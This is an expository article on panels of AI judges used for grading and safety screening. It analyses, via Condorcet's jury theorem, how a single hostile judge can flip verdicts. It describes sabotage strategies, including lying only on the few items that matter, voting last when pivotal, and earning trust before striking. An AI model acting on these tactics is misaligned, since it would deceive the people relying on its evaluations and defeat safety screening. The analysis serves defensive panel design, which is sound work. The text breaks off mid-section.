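# When one strategic participant defeats a majority vote of AI judges

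## AI judges, panels and the jury theorem

An AI judge is a language model that scores, compares or labels content, most often the output of another language model. Developers use AI judges to mark benchmark answers, rank competing models and screen messages for material that breaks a safety policy. Many now give the same item to several judges, called a panel, and combine their verdicts by a vote or an average. The method of combining them is the panel's aggregation rule. The standard argument for panels comes from a theorem about juries that the French mathematician Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. The theorem assumes that judges make mistakes independently and vote for the verdict they think is correct. AI judges can't be relied on to meet either condition, and even one judge that deliberately votes for a wrong verdict violates the second.

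### What an AI judge does

The judge receives a prompt containing the material to assess and instructions for assessing it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes three common formats. The judge may score one response on a scale, such as 1 to 10, pick the better of two responses, or score a response against a reference answer. A reference answer helps on factual questions where the judge's own knowledge is unreliable.

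In *HandsOnAid*, Salvi, Muna and Mushfique (2026) used the reference format to test a small model they built to give first-aid advice on a phone without a network connection. One of their 41 questions concerns a forearm wound that is still bleeding after ten minutes of firm pressure. According to the reference answer, which a medical professional reviewed, the helper should apply a tourniquet 5 to 7 centimetres above the wound, tighten it until the bleeding stops and write the time on the skin. Each judge saw the question, the reference, the model's answer and a rubric running from 0 to 5. A 5 meant that a layperson could follow the answer alone. An answer that only advised calling the emergency services could score at most 2, and one dangerous instruction, such as removing a tourniquet, reduced the score to 0 or 1 however good the rest was.

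Four models from different vendors judged the answers. Salvi and his co-authors mixed in 45 control answers whose proper score range they knew beforehand, and all four judges scored every control within range. But on the real answers, any two judges gave the same score only 53–64% of the time, though they were within one point of each other 92–98% of the time.

In safety screening, the output is a label. The models in OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) read a developer's written policy and classify content under it. A forum operator, for instance, could define what counts as a threat, and the model would label each post as acceptable or in breach. A wrong verdict has a direct effect because the label may determine whether the post appears.

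### From one judge to a panel

A score depends a good deal on which judge gives it. In *ComplexIF* (2026), a benchmark for following complicated instructions, three judges marked the same saved responses from 14 models. The most lenient judge passed 68.1% on average and the strictest 61.2%. That 6.9-point gap is several times the 1.8 points between two successive versions of one tested model.

Judges also tend to favour their own output, and concern about this bias and about cost motivated the proposal that made panels popular. In early 2024 the usual judge was a single large model, GPT-4. In *Replacing Judges with Juries*, a paper from the AI company Cohere, Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) proposed replacing it with a "Panel of LLM Evaluators", made up of several smaller models from different families, each scoring separately. They tested one panel, consisting of Cohere's Command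 R, Anthropic's Haiku and OpenAI's GPT-3.5. They took the majority verdict when answers were simply right or wrong, and the average when judges scored on a scale from 1 to 5, because three judges often produced no clear majority on that scale.

The panel agreed with human annotators more closely than GPT-4 did on all three sets of questions, as measured by Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance). The panel scored 0.763 to GPT-4's 0.627 on one set, 0.906 to 0.841 on another, and 0.867 to 0.830 on the third. As a judge, GPT-4 also ranked another version of GPT-4 second among the models, while human voters ranked it fourth. The panel cost seven to eight times less to run than GPT-4.

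The result is a little weaker than it looks. On the question set with the largest gap, an instruction not to "overthink" raised GPT-4's score to 0.725, which closed most of that gap. Haiku alone scored 0.749 there, and it beat the panel on another set. The panel was steadier, always at or near the top, while no single judge was best on every set. Verga and colleagues noted that they had tried few panels and had not tested mathematics or reasoning.

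Others quickly adopted the idea. In *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard*, Jacovi, Wang and colleagues (2025) averaged the verdicts of three judges from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic on whether a response stayed faithful to a document, citing self-preference as their reason. The consortium MLCommons combines several evaluators in its safety benchmark, *AILuminate* (2025). It chose a rule for combining their verdicts that rarely passes an unsafe response as safe but flags many safe responses as unsafe, and it keeps the rule confidential so that nobody can use it to obtain a perfect score. Panels have not replaced single judges everywhere. For one of the tests in *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), the developers compared a mixed panel of three models with Gemini 2.5 Pro alone, found the same rankings, and kept the single judge because it was simpler.

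### Condorcet's jury theorem

Condorcet considered a group that decides between two alternatives, one of which is correct. Each member votes for the correct one with the same probability *p*, independently of the others, and the majority wins. With an odd number *n* of voters, the probability that the majority is right is

$$P_n = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

Each term is the probability that exactly *k* voters are right. The binomial coefficient counts the ways to choose *k* voters from *n*, and the sum runs over every *k* that makes a majority. If *p* is above one half, *P<sub>n</sub>* rises toward 1 as the group grows. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) applies the same model to panels of AI systems.

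Suppose three judges are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent. All three are right with probability 0.8³ = 0.512, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.384. The majority is therefore right 89.6% of the time, almost ten percentage points more than any single judge.

The same formula works against a panel of bad judges:

| Accuracy of each judge | 3 judges | 5 judges | 9 judges |
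|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 89.6% | 94.2% | 98.0% |
| 60% | 64.8% | 68.3% | 73.3% |
| 50% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 40% | 35.2% | 31.7% | 26.7% |

If two judges join a first, and each of the three is independently right with probability *p*, the new judges change the verdict only when both vote against the first. They correct a wrong verdict with probability (1 − *p*)*p*² and overturn a right one with probability *p*(1 − *p*)². At 80% accuracy these probabilities are 0.128 and 0.032, and the panel's gain in accuracy is the difference, 0.096. The first probability is larger only when *p* is above one half. Below one half, adding two judges lowers accuracy, and every further pair lowers it more.

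### What the theorem assumes

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems*, decisions must first be correct or incorrect by a standard that does not depend on who votes or how. A question about tourniquets meets this requirement, at least once the graders have fixed a medical guideline. "Which of these two replies is more helpful?" may not, because helpfulness can mean several things. If it doesn't, a larger panel has no single correct answer to converge on.

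The judges must also be competent, and about equally so. If they are unequal, a majority vote can be less accurate than the best judge. For example, if one judge is right 90% of the time, two others are right 60% of the time, and their errors are independent, the majority is right 79.2% of the time. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) reports a similar result, in which a majority vote of three judges did worse than the strongest of the three, at about five times the cost.

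The independence assumption causes the most trouble. AI judges often work in separate calls without seeing one another's output, but their votes can still have common causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists shared evidence, shared concepts and shared circumstances; AI judges also have overlapping training data and the same rubric. Dietrich and Spiekermann, in *Jury Theorems*, describe a dilemma. Across all cases, jurors may well be right more often than not, but their errors are correlated because some cases mislead everybody. Looking at one case at a time removes the correlation, but the jurors are no longer competent on the misleading cases.

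Suppose each of three judges is right with probability 0.95 on four fifths of the items and with probability 0.2 on the remaining fifth, where something in the answer misleads them. Each judge is still right 80% of the time overall, but the majority is right only 81.5% of the time, compared with 89.6% if the judges' errors were independent. A very large panel would be right 80% of the time, the same as a single judge. A unanimous verdict from the three judges is right 87% of the time, compared with 98.5% under independence. Real panels have this problem too. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) estimates that nine leading models carried about as much information as two independent judges.

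The last assumption is easy to miss because the formula includes votes but not beliefs. Condorcet's *p* is the probability that a judge's vote is correct. An honest judge votes for its own best assessment, so *p* is also the probability that this assessment is correct. But *p* is zero for a judge that knows the answer and always votes against it.

### Random error, shared error and deliberate misreporting

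A judge can therefore be bad in ways that need different remedies. The theorem deals with random error. If a judge occasionally misreads an answer, most of the others will usually read that answer correctly and outvote it, so adding judges helps with this kind of error.

When judges' errors are shared, they fall on the same items. Each judge may be honest and accurate on average, but adding more judges of the same kind mostly repeats the mistakes. A judge that makes different errors helps, as does an outside check on the answer.

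Deliberate misreporting differs from both because the judge chooses its errors to serve a purpose. A hostile judge, meaning one that votes to produce a wrong or self-serving verdict, need not be inaccurate overall. If it votes honestly on 990 items out of 1,000 and falsely on the ten that matter to it, its measured accuracy drops by at most one percentage point. Control answers of the kind that Salvi and colleagues used are a good test for incompetence, but they would catch this judge only if it also misreported on the controls. A judge that lies every time is less dangerous. Dietrich and Spiekermann observe that voters who learn that they are systematically wrong can become competent by reversing their judgments. Whoever runs a panel could likewise reverse the votes of a known, consistent liar, but this would not work on a selective liar, whose votes are mostly honest.

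Self-preference does not fit neatly into this scheme. A judge that overrates its own developer's models distorts the verdict in a particular direction, as a hostile judge would, but it may do so without any purpose.

### Two meanings of "strategic"

Strategic voting means choosing a vote for its effect on the outcome instead of reporting one's own assessment. In everyday use, the phrase suggests that the voter wants something the others do not, as a hostile judge does.

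Economists and political scientists who study juries often use "strategic" to describe jurors who all want the correct verdict but sometimes have reason to vote against their own opinion. Dietrich and Spiekermann give the example of a juror, one of eleven, whose private information points to guilt. Her vote is pivotal, meaning that it decides the verdict, only when the other ten split five to five. Such a split would itself be a reason to doubt the defendant's guilt, so she may vote to acquit. Changing the voting rule can make honest voting her best choice again because she wants the correct verdict, but it gives no such assurance against a voter who wants the verdict to be wrong.

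### What a hostile participant may know and do

Studies of hostile judges reach very different conclusions about how much damage one participant can do, mostly because they give that participant different powers.

One such power is knowledge of the right answer, which lets a saboteur vote against it every time. A saboteur that is right only 80% of the time, and votes the opposite of what it believes, will accidentally vote correctly on 20% of the items. A participant with a fixed favourite, such as a judge that always votes for its own developer's model, does not need to know the right answer.

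A strategic judge also benefits from seeing the other votes. Without them, it must spread its false votes over many items and may change nothing on most of them. If it votes last and sees the tally, it can lie only when its vote would decide the outcome and agree with the majority the rest of the time, which makes it more effective and harder to detect. Knowing the aggregation rule gives a weaker form of the same advantage, which outsiders lack with MLCommons because it keeps its rule secret.

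A participant can have more influence by sending messages that the judges read than by voting. Under majority rule its ballot counts only once (though an extreme score can weigh more on a panel that averages scores), while a message can change every other vote, and its sender need not be a judge. Jury theorists have studied a simple version of this, in which each voter copies an opinion leader with probability *f* and otherwise votes independently, judging correctly with probability *p*. When the leader is wrong, each other voter has a (1 − *f*)*p* chance of being right, because they must both avoid copying and judge correctly. A large group will reliably reach the right verdict only if this chance exceeds one half, so *f* must stay below 1 − 1/(2*p*), the limit that Dietrich and Spiekermann report. For judges who are right 80% of the time, the limit is 37.5%. If they copy a wrong leader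 more often than that, a large enough panel will almost always reach the wrong verdict, even though most of its members would have voted correctly on their own.

Finally, the participant may act once or over a long series of items. Repetition helps the defence at first, because whoever runs the panel can compare each judge's past votes with known answers and give less weight to those that did poorly. But it also lets a saboteur vote honestly until it has earned a large weight, then use that weight on the one item it is targeting.

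## Calculations: what one hostile vote costs a panel

Suppose one judge on a panel knows the right answer to every item and always votes against it, while the others meet Condorcet's assumptions and are each right with probability *p*. The arithmetic behind his theorem then gives the panel's loss of accuracy, which is large in a panel of three and shrinks quickly as the panel grows, provided the honest judges' errors are independent.

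### The accuracy of a panel with one hostile judge

A panel of 2*m* + 1 judges needs *m* + 1 correct votes for a correct verdict. The hostile judge supplies none of them, so at least *m* + 1 of the 2*m* honest judges must be right. This happens with probability

$$H_m = \sum_{k=m+1}^{2m} \binom{2m}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{2m-k}$$

In a panel of three, *m* is 1 and both honest judges must be right. At 80% accuracy, both are right 64% of the time, while a majority of three honest judges is right 89.6% of the time.

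To see where the loss comes from, leave one seat empty and count the other 2*m* votes. If at least *m* + 1 of them are right, the panel will be right whoever takes the empty seat, and if fewer than *m* are right, it will be wrong. The last seat matters only when the others split *m* to *m*. An honest judge would then vote correctly with probability *p*, and a hostile judge never would. Replacing an honest judge with a hostile one therefore lowers the panel's accuracy by

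$$p \binom{2m}{m}\, p^m (1-p)^m$$

which is *p* times the chance that the honest judges split evenly. Gelman (2003), in *Forming Voting Blocs and Coalitions as a Prisoner's Dilemma*, defines a vote's power as the change in the probability of an outcome when that vote flips. On a panel like this one, a judge's power is exactly the chance of an even split among the others.

| Panel size | Even split, *p* = 80% | All honest | One hostile | Even split, *p* = 70% | All honest | One hostile |
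|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 32.0% | 89.6% | 64.0% | 42.0% | 78.4% | 49.0% |
| 5 | 15.4% | 94.2% | 81.9% | 26.5% | 83.7% | 65.2% |
| 7 | 8.2% | 96.7% | 90.1% | 18.5% | 87.4% | 74.4% |
| 9 | 4.6% | 98.0% | 94.4% | 13.6% | 90.1% | 80.6% |

If each honest judge is right with probability *p*, a panel of three with one hostile member is right with probability *p*². That is worse than a single honest judge, unless the judge never errs. At 80% accuracy, a panel with one hostile member needs five judges to beat a single honest judge. It needs seven at 70% and eleven at 60%. Five are enough only if accuracy exceeds about 77%.

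When honest judges are 80% accurate, replacing one of nine with a saboteur lowers the panel's accuracy about as much as removing four of them. The panel with the saboteur is right 94.4% of the time, and a panel of five honest judges is right 94.2% of the time. When honest judges are 70% accurate, the saboteur lowers the panel's accuracy about as much as removing six.

One hostile vote can do more damage than cancelling one honest vote. *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (2021) proves the jury theorem by adding voters in pairs, which can change the verdict only if the earlier majority was a single vote. If the new pair is one honest judge and one hostile one, their votes cancel when the honest judge is right. When the honest judge is wrong, both votes are wrong, and together they overturn a correct majority of one. The pair can never correct a wrong verdict. Adding it to three honest judges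 lowers the panel's accuracy from 89.6% to 81.9%.

Average accuracy poorly predicts this kind of damage. *More, better or different?* (2024) describes a result by the statistician Wassily Hoeffding on how to compose a jury with a given average accuracy. Three judges who are each right 70% of the time reach the right verdict 78.4% of the time. Three judges with accuracies of 100%, 100% and 10% have the same average, but their majority is always right. The third judge is almost as bad as a saboteur but does no harm, because the other two always agree.

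Whoever runs the panel could also remove the saboteur's advantage by using the verdict of one judge drawn at random. A hostile judge would then decide only its share of the items, one in five on a panel of five. Tilley (2014), in *N Angry Men*, proves that majority voting beats such a random ballot if the voters are independent, none is right less than half the time, and at least one is right more than half the time. A panel with a hostile judge doesn't meet these conditions, but majority voting still does better when honest judges are right 80% of the time. On a panel of three, it gives the correct verdict on 64.0% of items, compared with 53.3% for the random ballot. If honest judges are right only 60% of the time, the random ballot is better on a panel of three, at 40% to 36%, and very slightly better on a panel of five.

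A more practical defence is to check each verdict's margin. *Subspace Methods That Are Resistant to a Limited Number of Features Corrupted by an Adversary* (2019), which studies classifiers with corrupted inputs, uses the fact that *c* corrupted votes cannot change a verdict won by more than 2*c* votes. If an odd panel has at most one hostile member, that member therefore cannot change a verdict won by three or more votes. Suppose a panel has nine judges, one of them hostile, and each honest judge is right 80% of the time. The panel decides 19.3% of items by a single vote, including the 4.6% on which the honest judges split evenly and the hostile vote prevails. If a person rechecked all the one-vote verdicts, the hostile judge's vote could no longer decide any item. The panel would still give wrong verdicts on only about 1% of all items, those on which at least five of the eight honest judges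 were wrong.

### When the hostile share stays the same

A panel with one hostile judge becomes more accurate as it grows, because that judge is a smaller part of the panel. The result is different if the number of hostile judges also grows, as it would if an attacker controlled a fixed share of the pool that supplies the judges.

*Aggregate Disambiguation Systems* (Lago, Castellana and Nemše, 2026) analyses a panel in which each member is hostile with probability *α*. A randomly drawn member votes for the honest judges' side with probability (1 − *α*)*p*, where *p* is the chance that an honest judge supports that side. A large panel reaches the honest verdict only if this product exceeds one half, which is the same condition as for judges who sometimes copy a wrong opinion leader. The limit on *α* is therefore again 37.5% when *p* is 80%, and it falls to 16.7% when *p* is 60%.

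A stronger attacker could corrupt only votes for the honest verdict. If 80% of a large panel supports that verdict, switching 30% of all the votes is enough to produce a tie. Lago and colleagues conclude that no single percentage of hostile judges is safe. The tolerable share depends on the panel's size, the attacker's methods and how clearly the honest judges favour one verdict, which varies from item to item.

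### When honest judges share errors

Shared errors change both the accuracy of the honest panel and the chance of an even split. In the simplest model, the honest judges all copy one verdict on some of the items, and that verdict is right with probability *p*. They never split on those items, so a single hostile vote cannot change the result, but the panel is only as accurate as one judge.

Suppose the honest judges copy the same answer on half the items, with *p* at 80%. Five honest judges are then right 87.1% of the time, compared with 94.2% when they vote independently. Replacing one of them with a hostile judge lowers accuracy by 6.1 percentage points instead of 12.3. On a panel of three with one hostile judge, copying raises accuracy from 64% to 72%, because the two honest judges disagree less often. If the honest judges copy on every item, either panel is right 80% of the time, with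 or without the hostile judge.

Copying is an extreme case. More often, judges share errors because some items are harder for all of them. A convenient model draws the judges' accuracy on each item from a beta distribution, which describes quantities between 0 and 1. Beta(2, 0.5) has a mean of 0.8. It makes most items easy, but on about 12% of them each judge is more likely to be wrong than right.

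Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, found that a model of this type fits real panels well. They built juries by asking the same AI judge for several verdicts on each item and taking the majority. Predictions of the juries' accuracy that assumed independent errors were off by a median of 7.8 percentage points on one benchmark and 9.3 on another. The beta model reduced these figures to 0.8 and 0.4 points. Some improvement was expected, because Yang and colleagues estimated the model's correlation parameter from the same votes, but the gap is too large to dismiss. Beta(2, 0.5) implies a correlation of 0.29 between two judges' errors, much lower than the 0.66 to 0.97 they estimated on the first benchmark.

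With difficulty varying in this way, the calculation gives:

| Panel size | All honest | One hostile |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 83.8% | 68.6% |
| 5 | 85.2% | 77.6% |
| 7 | 86.0% | 81.0% |
| 9 | 86.5% | 82.8% |

When items vary in difficulty, the saboteur lowers a three-judge panel's accuracy by 15.2 points, compared with 25.6 when all items are equally hard. With nine judges the loss is 3.7 points in both cases, and on larger panels the saboteur does more damage when difficulty varies. The break-even panel size rises from five judges to seven because the honest members gain so little from one another. Even a huge panel of honest judges would be right only 88.4% of the time.

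An even split among the other judges is evidence that the item is hard, so an honest judge in the last seat would be right less often than its average. On the panel of nine, it would be right only 57% of the time when the other eight split evenly. Multiplying the overall chance of a split by 80% would therefore overstate the damage from a hostile vote.

### How often one vote decides

The two models differ much more on a large panel. With 40 honest judges and one hostile judge, the hostile vote decides the verdict only when the honest judges split 20 to 20.

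| How the 40 honest judges vote | Chance of a 20–20 split |
|---|---|
| Each tosses a fair coin | 12.5% |
| Each is right 80% of the time, independently | 0.0017% |
| Accuracy varies across items as Beta(2, 0.5) | about 1.3% |
| Accuracy is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100% | 2.4% |
| All copy one verdict | 0% |

The judges have the same average accuracy in the second and third rows, but an even split is almost 800 times as likely in the third. Independent judges with 80% accuracy on every item almost never split evenly. Items that the judges get right about half the time are rare under Beta(2, 0.5), but they produce nearly all the close votes.

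Political scientists have argued about the same problem for decades, because the power of a citizen's vote also depends on how often the other votes tie. In the 1940s, the psychiatrist Lionel Penrose began by treating each vote as a coin flip. *Square root voting system, optimal threshold and π* (2011) explains that his calculation assumes the votes are uncorrelated. The chance of being decisive then falls only with the square root of the number of voters, *N*, and is about 0.8/√*N*.

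*Correlation, Partitioning and the Probability of Casting a Decisive Vote under the Majority Rule* (Le Breton, Lepelley and Smaoui, 2016) compares this model with one in which all voters share a randomly drawn probability of supporting one side. If every value of that probability is equally likely, the chance of a decisive vote is exactly 1/*N*, as in the fourth row of the table. According to *Voting power in the Council of the European Union* (2023), the two assumptions underlie the two most popular measures of voting power, the Banzhaf and Shapley–Shubik indices.

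Le Breton and colleagues then divide the voters into groups, with votes correlated within each group but independent between groups. With many small groups, the chance that one vote is decisive still falls as 1/√*N*. With a fixed number of groups that grow with the electorate, it falls as 1/*N*. A panel that keeps adding judges from the same few model families resembles the second arrangement. Le Breton and colleagues also recount how Penrose detected blocs in American presidential elections. If voters were independent, the squared difference between the two sides' votes, divided by the number of voters, would average 1. Penrose found a much larger figure and read it as the approximate size of the blocs.

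Real elections support the 1/*N* rule. Gelman, Katz and Bafumi (2004), in *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work*, tested the coin-flip model on American and European elections and rejected it because it predicts too many close results in large electorates. *The Empirical Frequency of a Pivotal Vote* finds that one-vote margins become rarer in inverse proportion to electorate size, except among the smallest American elections.

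Gelman and colleagues also give a formula that applies directly to AI judges. In a large electorate, the chance that one vote decides the outcome is roughly the probability density of the vote share at one half, divided by the number of voters. The density of Beta(2, 0.5) at one half is 0.53, and dividing by 40 gives 1.3%, the figure in the table. To estimate a saboteur's power, the operator of a large panel therefore needs to know how many items split the honest judges almost evenly, not just the judges' average accuracy.

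In *A new argument for estimating the probability that your vote will be decisive* (2024), posted on Gelman's blog, the philosopher Toby Ord gives a lower bound that requires even less information. If the distribution of the vote share has a single peak, the chance of a decisive vote is at least the underdog's chance of winning divided by half the number of voters. On a panel of competent judges, the underdog is the wrong answer. Under Beta(2, 0.5), 40 honest judges produce a wrong majority on about 12% of the items, so the bound is about 0.6%, roughly half the true value. A large panel that still makes many mistakes must therefore have some close votes, unless its vote shares have more than one peak, as happens when the judges all copy one another and their votes pile up at both ends.

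Lago and colleagues provide a little evidence on how often AI judges are closely divided. They collected 40 verdicts from AI models on each of 50 cases. On 47 of the cases, a random panel of seven drawn from the 40 would match the full majority at least 99% of the time. After an attacker flipped two of the 40 votes on each case in the most damaging direction, the number of such cases fell to 46, and after four flips it fell to 44. So one or two hostile votes would have mattered on very few of these cases. But the researchers chose the cases by hand and deliberately included many clear ones. The majority may also be wrong even when a panel reliably reproduces it, because judges that share a mistake also produce a wide margin.

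### A hostile judge that does not know the answer

So far, the saboteur has known the correct answer. One that can only invert its own opinion does less damage. If its vote is right with probability *r*, independently of the others, it lowers the panel's accuracy by (*p* − *r*) times the chance that the other judges split evenly. If it is as capable as the other judges and always inverts its opinion, *r* = 1 − *p*. When *p* is 80%, a panel of five with this saboteur is right 85.0% of the time, compared with 81.9% when the saboteur knows the answer. For a panel of three, the figures are 70.4% and 64.0%.

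A hostile judge may do more damage by always giving the same verdict than by inverting its opinion. Kailkhura, Han and colleagues (2013) studied a similar problem in *Distributed Bayesian Detection with Byzantine Data*, where sensors report whether a signal is present and an attacker controls some of them. Engineers call a component "Byzantine" if it may behave arbitrarily, including by lying. Each compromised sensor sees only its own reading. If the attacker controls a limited share of the sensors, the worst attack on a majority vote is always one of three policies: report a signal every time, never report one, or invert every reading. Mixing these policies at random gains the attacker nothing. If half the sensors are compromised and invert every reading, the combined reports contain no information about whether a signal is present.

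The most harmful policy depends partly on how common the signal is. Suppose 5% of the posts on a forum break its rules, and each honest judge is right 80% of the time on both kinds of post. A judge that flags everything is right on 5% of posts, while one that inverts its opinion is right on 20%. Flagging everything therefore reduces a five-judge panel's overall accuracy more, to 82.7%, compared with 85.0% for inversion.

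A hostile judge that never flags anything is right on 95% of the posts, a higher rate than the honest judges achieve, and it raises the panel's overall accuracy from 94.2% to 96.5%. But the panel then catches only 81.9% of the violations, down from 94.2%. Anyone who ranked the five judges by overall accuracy would put the hostile one first. A judge with a fixed preference, such as for passing whatever its developer's model writes, can also score well on overall accuracy when its preferred verdict is usually correct. The operator has to measure missed violations and false alarms separately to notice the damage.

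### Rules for flagging content

Two results support majority voting when the two possible errors are equally serious. *Majority Voting and the Condorcet's Jury Theorem* (2020) proves that no other rule makes fewer errors if the judges are independent and equally accurate and both answers are equally likely beforehand. *Designing Stable Elections* (2020) considers an adversary who can change a given number of votes after seeing them all. Among rules under which each side wins on half of all possible combinations of votes, majority voting has the fewest combinations where this adversary can change the result.

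Safety screening often meets neither condition. Violations are usually rare, and missing one may be much worse than wrongly blocking a harmless post. The operator can instead choose a threshold *k* and flag a post when at least *k* of the *n* judges flag it. As *Spectrum Sensing Under Hardware Constraints* (2015) notes for radio receivers, a threshold of 1 means one report is enough, a threshold of *n* requires unanimity, and majority voting lies between them.

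The table below is for five judges. Each honest judge flags 80% of the violations and, by mistake, 10% of the acceptable posts. A hostile judge either flags no posts, to hide violations, or flags every post, to cause false alarms.

| Flags needed | Violations caught, all honest | Violations caught, one judge never flags | Acceptable posts flagged, all honest | Acceptable posts flagged, one judge always flags |
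|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (any flag) | 99.97% | 99.8% | 41.0% | 100% |
| 2 | 99.3% | 97.3% | 8.1% | 34.4% |
| 3 (majority) | 94.2% | 81.9% | 0.9% | 5.2% |
| 5 (unanimity) | 32.8% | 0% | 0.001% | 0.01% |

Under the any-flag rule, one hostile judge can force a false alarm on any post, but it can rarely hide a violation, because all four honest judges would have to miss it. Under unanimity, it can hide every violation by withholding its flag, but it can force a false alarm only if all four honest judges wrongly flag the post. (Strategic voting by honest judges can make unanimity perform differently.) Under majority voting, it can do neither alone. It can hide a violation if two of the four honest judges miss it, and it can force a false alarm if two of them flag an acceptable post.

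If a flag needs *k* of *n* votes, *k* hostile judges can force one without help, and *n* − *k* + 1 can prevent one. With any threshold from 2 to *n* − 1, a single judge can do neither alone. A threshold of 2 looks attractive in the table if violations are the main worry, but a judge that flags everything would then get a third of the acceptable posts blocked. The operator would probably notice this quickly, whereas a judge that withholds its flags is harder to detect.

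The any-flag rule can still be the right choice. In *Attack Prevention for Collaborative Spectrum Sensing in Cognitive Radio Networks* (2011), radios share reports on whether a channel is in use, because transmitting on an occupied channel causes a collision. If all the radios are honest and the penalty for a collision is high enough, the any-flag rule is the best threshold. Adding radios reduces missed signals but increases false alarms. One dishonest radio could keep the channel idle by always reporting that it is busy.

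Panels with an even number of judges also need a rule for ties. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) analyses a panel that labels content unsafe when at least half the judges do. With four judges, two flags are enough. A hostile judge can therefore cause a false alarm if just one of the three honest judges errs, but it can hide a violation only if two of them miss it.

Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Consensus*, tested a low threshold for rejection on real AI judges. Fourteen models assessed comments that AI systems had written to help students fix 366 faulty Python programs. Most judges accepted more than 96% of the valid comments, but they typically rejected fewer than 25% of the invalid ones. Majority voting did not help, and rejected only 19.2% of the invalid comments. With a "minority veto", under which four votes out of 14 were enough to reject a comment, the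 panel rejected 30.9% of the invalid comments and still accepted 95.5% of the valid ones. Jain and colleagues also used the panel to estimate what share of each system's comments was valid. After they repaired missing data, the largest error was 2.8 percentage points with the veto and 4.8 with majority voting.

The false rejections are more evidence of shared errors. If each judge had wrongly rejected 4% of the valid comments independently, about 0.2% of those comments would have drawn four or more rejections. The veto wrongly rejected 4.5%. A few judges were stricter than the rest, which explains part of the difference but probably not most of it.

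Choosing the threshold also requires known answers. Jain and colleagues chose four by comparing the panel's verdicts with human labels, and a different task could need a different number. Because the veto deliberately favors rejection, four hostile judges could have any valid comment rejected, while it would take eleven to guarantee that an invalid one passed. In practice, a saboteur would rarely need that many to protect an invalid comment, since the panel passed 69% of the invalid comments without any sabotage.

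## Game theory: strategic voting and informed minorities

The calculations so far assumed that every honest judge votes for its own assessment. In game-theoretic models, every judge can vote strategically instead. Strategic voting by judges that all want the right verdict can weaken a safeguard or let a few informed judges prevail over a biased judge, depending on the aggregation rule. Strategic voting helps much less against a judge that wants the wrong verdict.

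### Voting as if the vote decides

Like the juror on the panel of eleven described earlier, a judge that cares only about the verdict should vote as if it were pivotal, and take into account what such a close split would reveal. Most earlier proofs of Condorcet's jury theorem assumed that voters who share an aim vote sincerely, meaning that each votes for whatever looks better on its own information. *Information Aggregation, Rationality, and the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (Austen-Smith and Banks, 1996) showed that sincere voting by everyone is generally not a Nash equilibrium, a situation in which no voter could do better by changing only its own behaviour.

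Suppose each of *n* jurors receives one private signal, "guilty" or "innocent", which is right with probability *p*. Guilt and innocence are equally likely beforehand, both kinds of error are equally bad, and the jury convicts if at least *k* members vote guilty. If everybody votes according to their signal, a juror is pivotal when exactly *k* − 1 of the others have guilty signals. Each guilty signal multiplies the odds of guilt by *p*/(1 − *p*), and each innocent signal divides them by the same amount. For a pivotal juror, the odds of guilt are therefore

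$$\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{2k-n} \text{ with a guilty signal,} \qquad \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{2k-n-2} \text{ with an innocent one.}$$

Following the signal is best in both cases only if the first figure is at least 1 and the second at most 1, so *k* must lie between *n*/2 and *n*/2 + 1. For an odd jury, only simple majority qualifies. Under that rule, the other votes cancel out when a juror is pivotal, so the juror's own signal determines the best vote. Ben-Yashar (2024) proves in *Manipulations in Democracy?* that sincere voting is also an equilibrium under majority rule when jurors hold different numbers of signals, if the two possible truths are fully symmetric.

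A small asymmetry is enough to invalidate this result. In Ben-Yashar's example, three voters are each right 90% of the time if the defendant is guilty but only 60% of the time if the defendant is innocent. Two of them disagree about 18% of guilty defendants and 48% of innocent ones, so disagreement is evidence of innocence. If the third voter has a guilty signal, the chance of guilt is 69% based on that signal alone. But her vote is pivotal only when the other two disagree, and the chance of guilt is then 46%, so she should vote to acquit. If she always votes to acquit while the others vote sincerely, the jury's accuracy rises from 81.0% to 82.5%.

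The AI judges that Jain and colleagues tested were also lopsided, in that they were much better at accepting valid comments than at rejecting invalid ones. Suppose two judges accept 96% of valid comments and reject 25% of invalid ones, that they err independently, and that half of all comments are valid. The two will disagree about roughly 8% of the valid comments and 38% of the invalid ones. A third judge's vote is pivotal only when the other two disagree, and in that case the comment is probably invalid, even if the third judge would have accepted it. A strategic judge would therefore reject more often, which moves the panel in the same direction as the minority veto.

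### When all the judges want the right verdict

In 1998 the economist Andrew McLennan replied to Austen-Smith and Banks that whenever sincere voting makes a majority more reliable than an individual, some equilibrium does too. The members all want the right verdict, so if one of them could do better by departing from the group's most accurate voting plan, the departure would make the group more accurate. But no plan is more accurate than that one, so it must be an equilibrium, and it is at least as accurate as sincere voting.

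In Ben-Yashar's example, the best plan is for two voters to follow their signals while the third always acquits. The third voter's record looks exactly like that of a partisan, a voter with a fixed favourite, so an auditor cannot tell from its votes alone whether it is helping the panel or serving an interest.

McLennan's argument shows that a good equilibrium exists, but the group may end up in a worse one. For example, if everyone always votes to accept a proposal, no single voter can change the result, so nobody gains by switching (Deng, Tao and Wang, 2024, *Aggregation of Antagonistic Contingent Preferences*). McLennan's argument also doesn't cover a group with one member who wants the wrong verdict.

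### Why unanimity can convict the innocent

Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998) argue in *Convicting the Innocent* that strategic voting undermines the protection that requiring a unanimous vote to convict seems to give innocent defendants.

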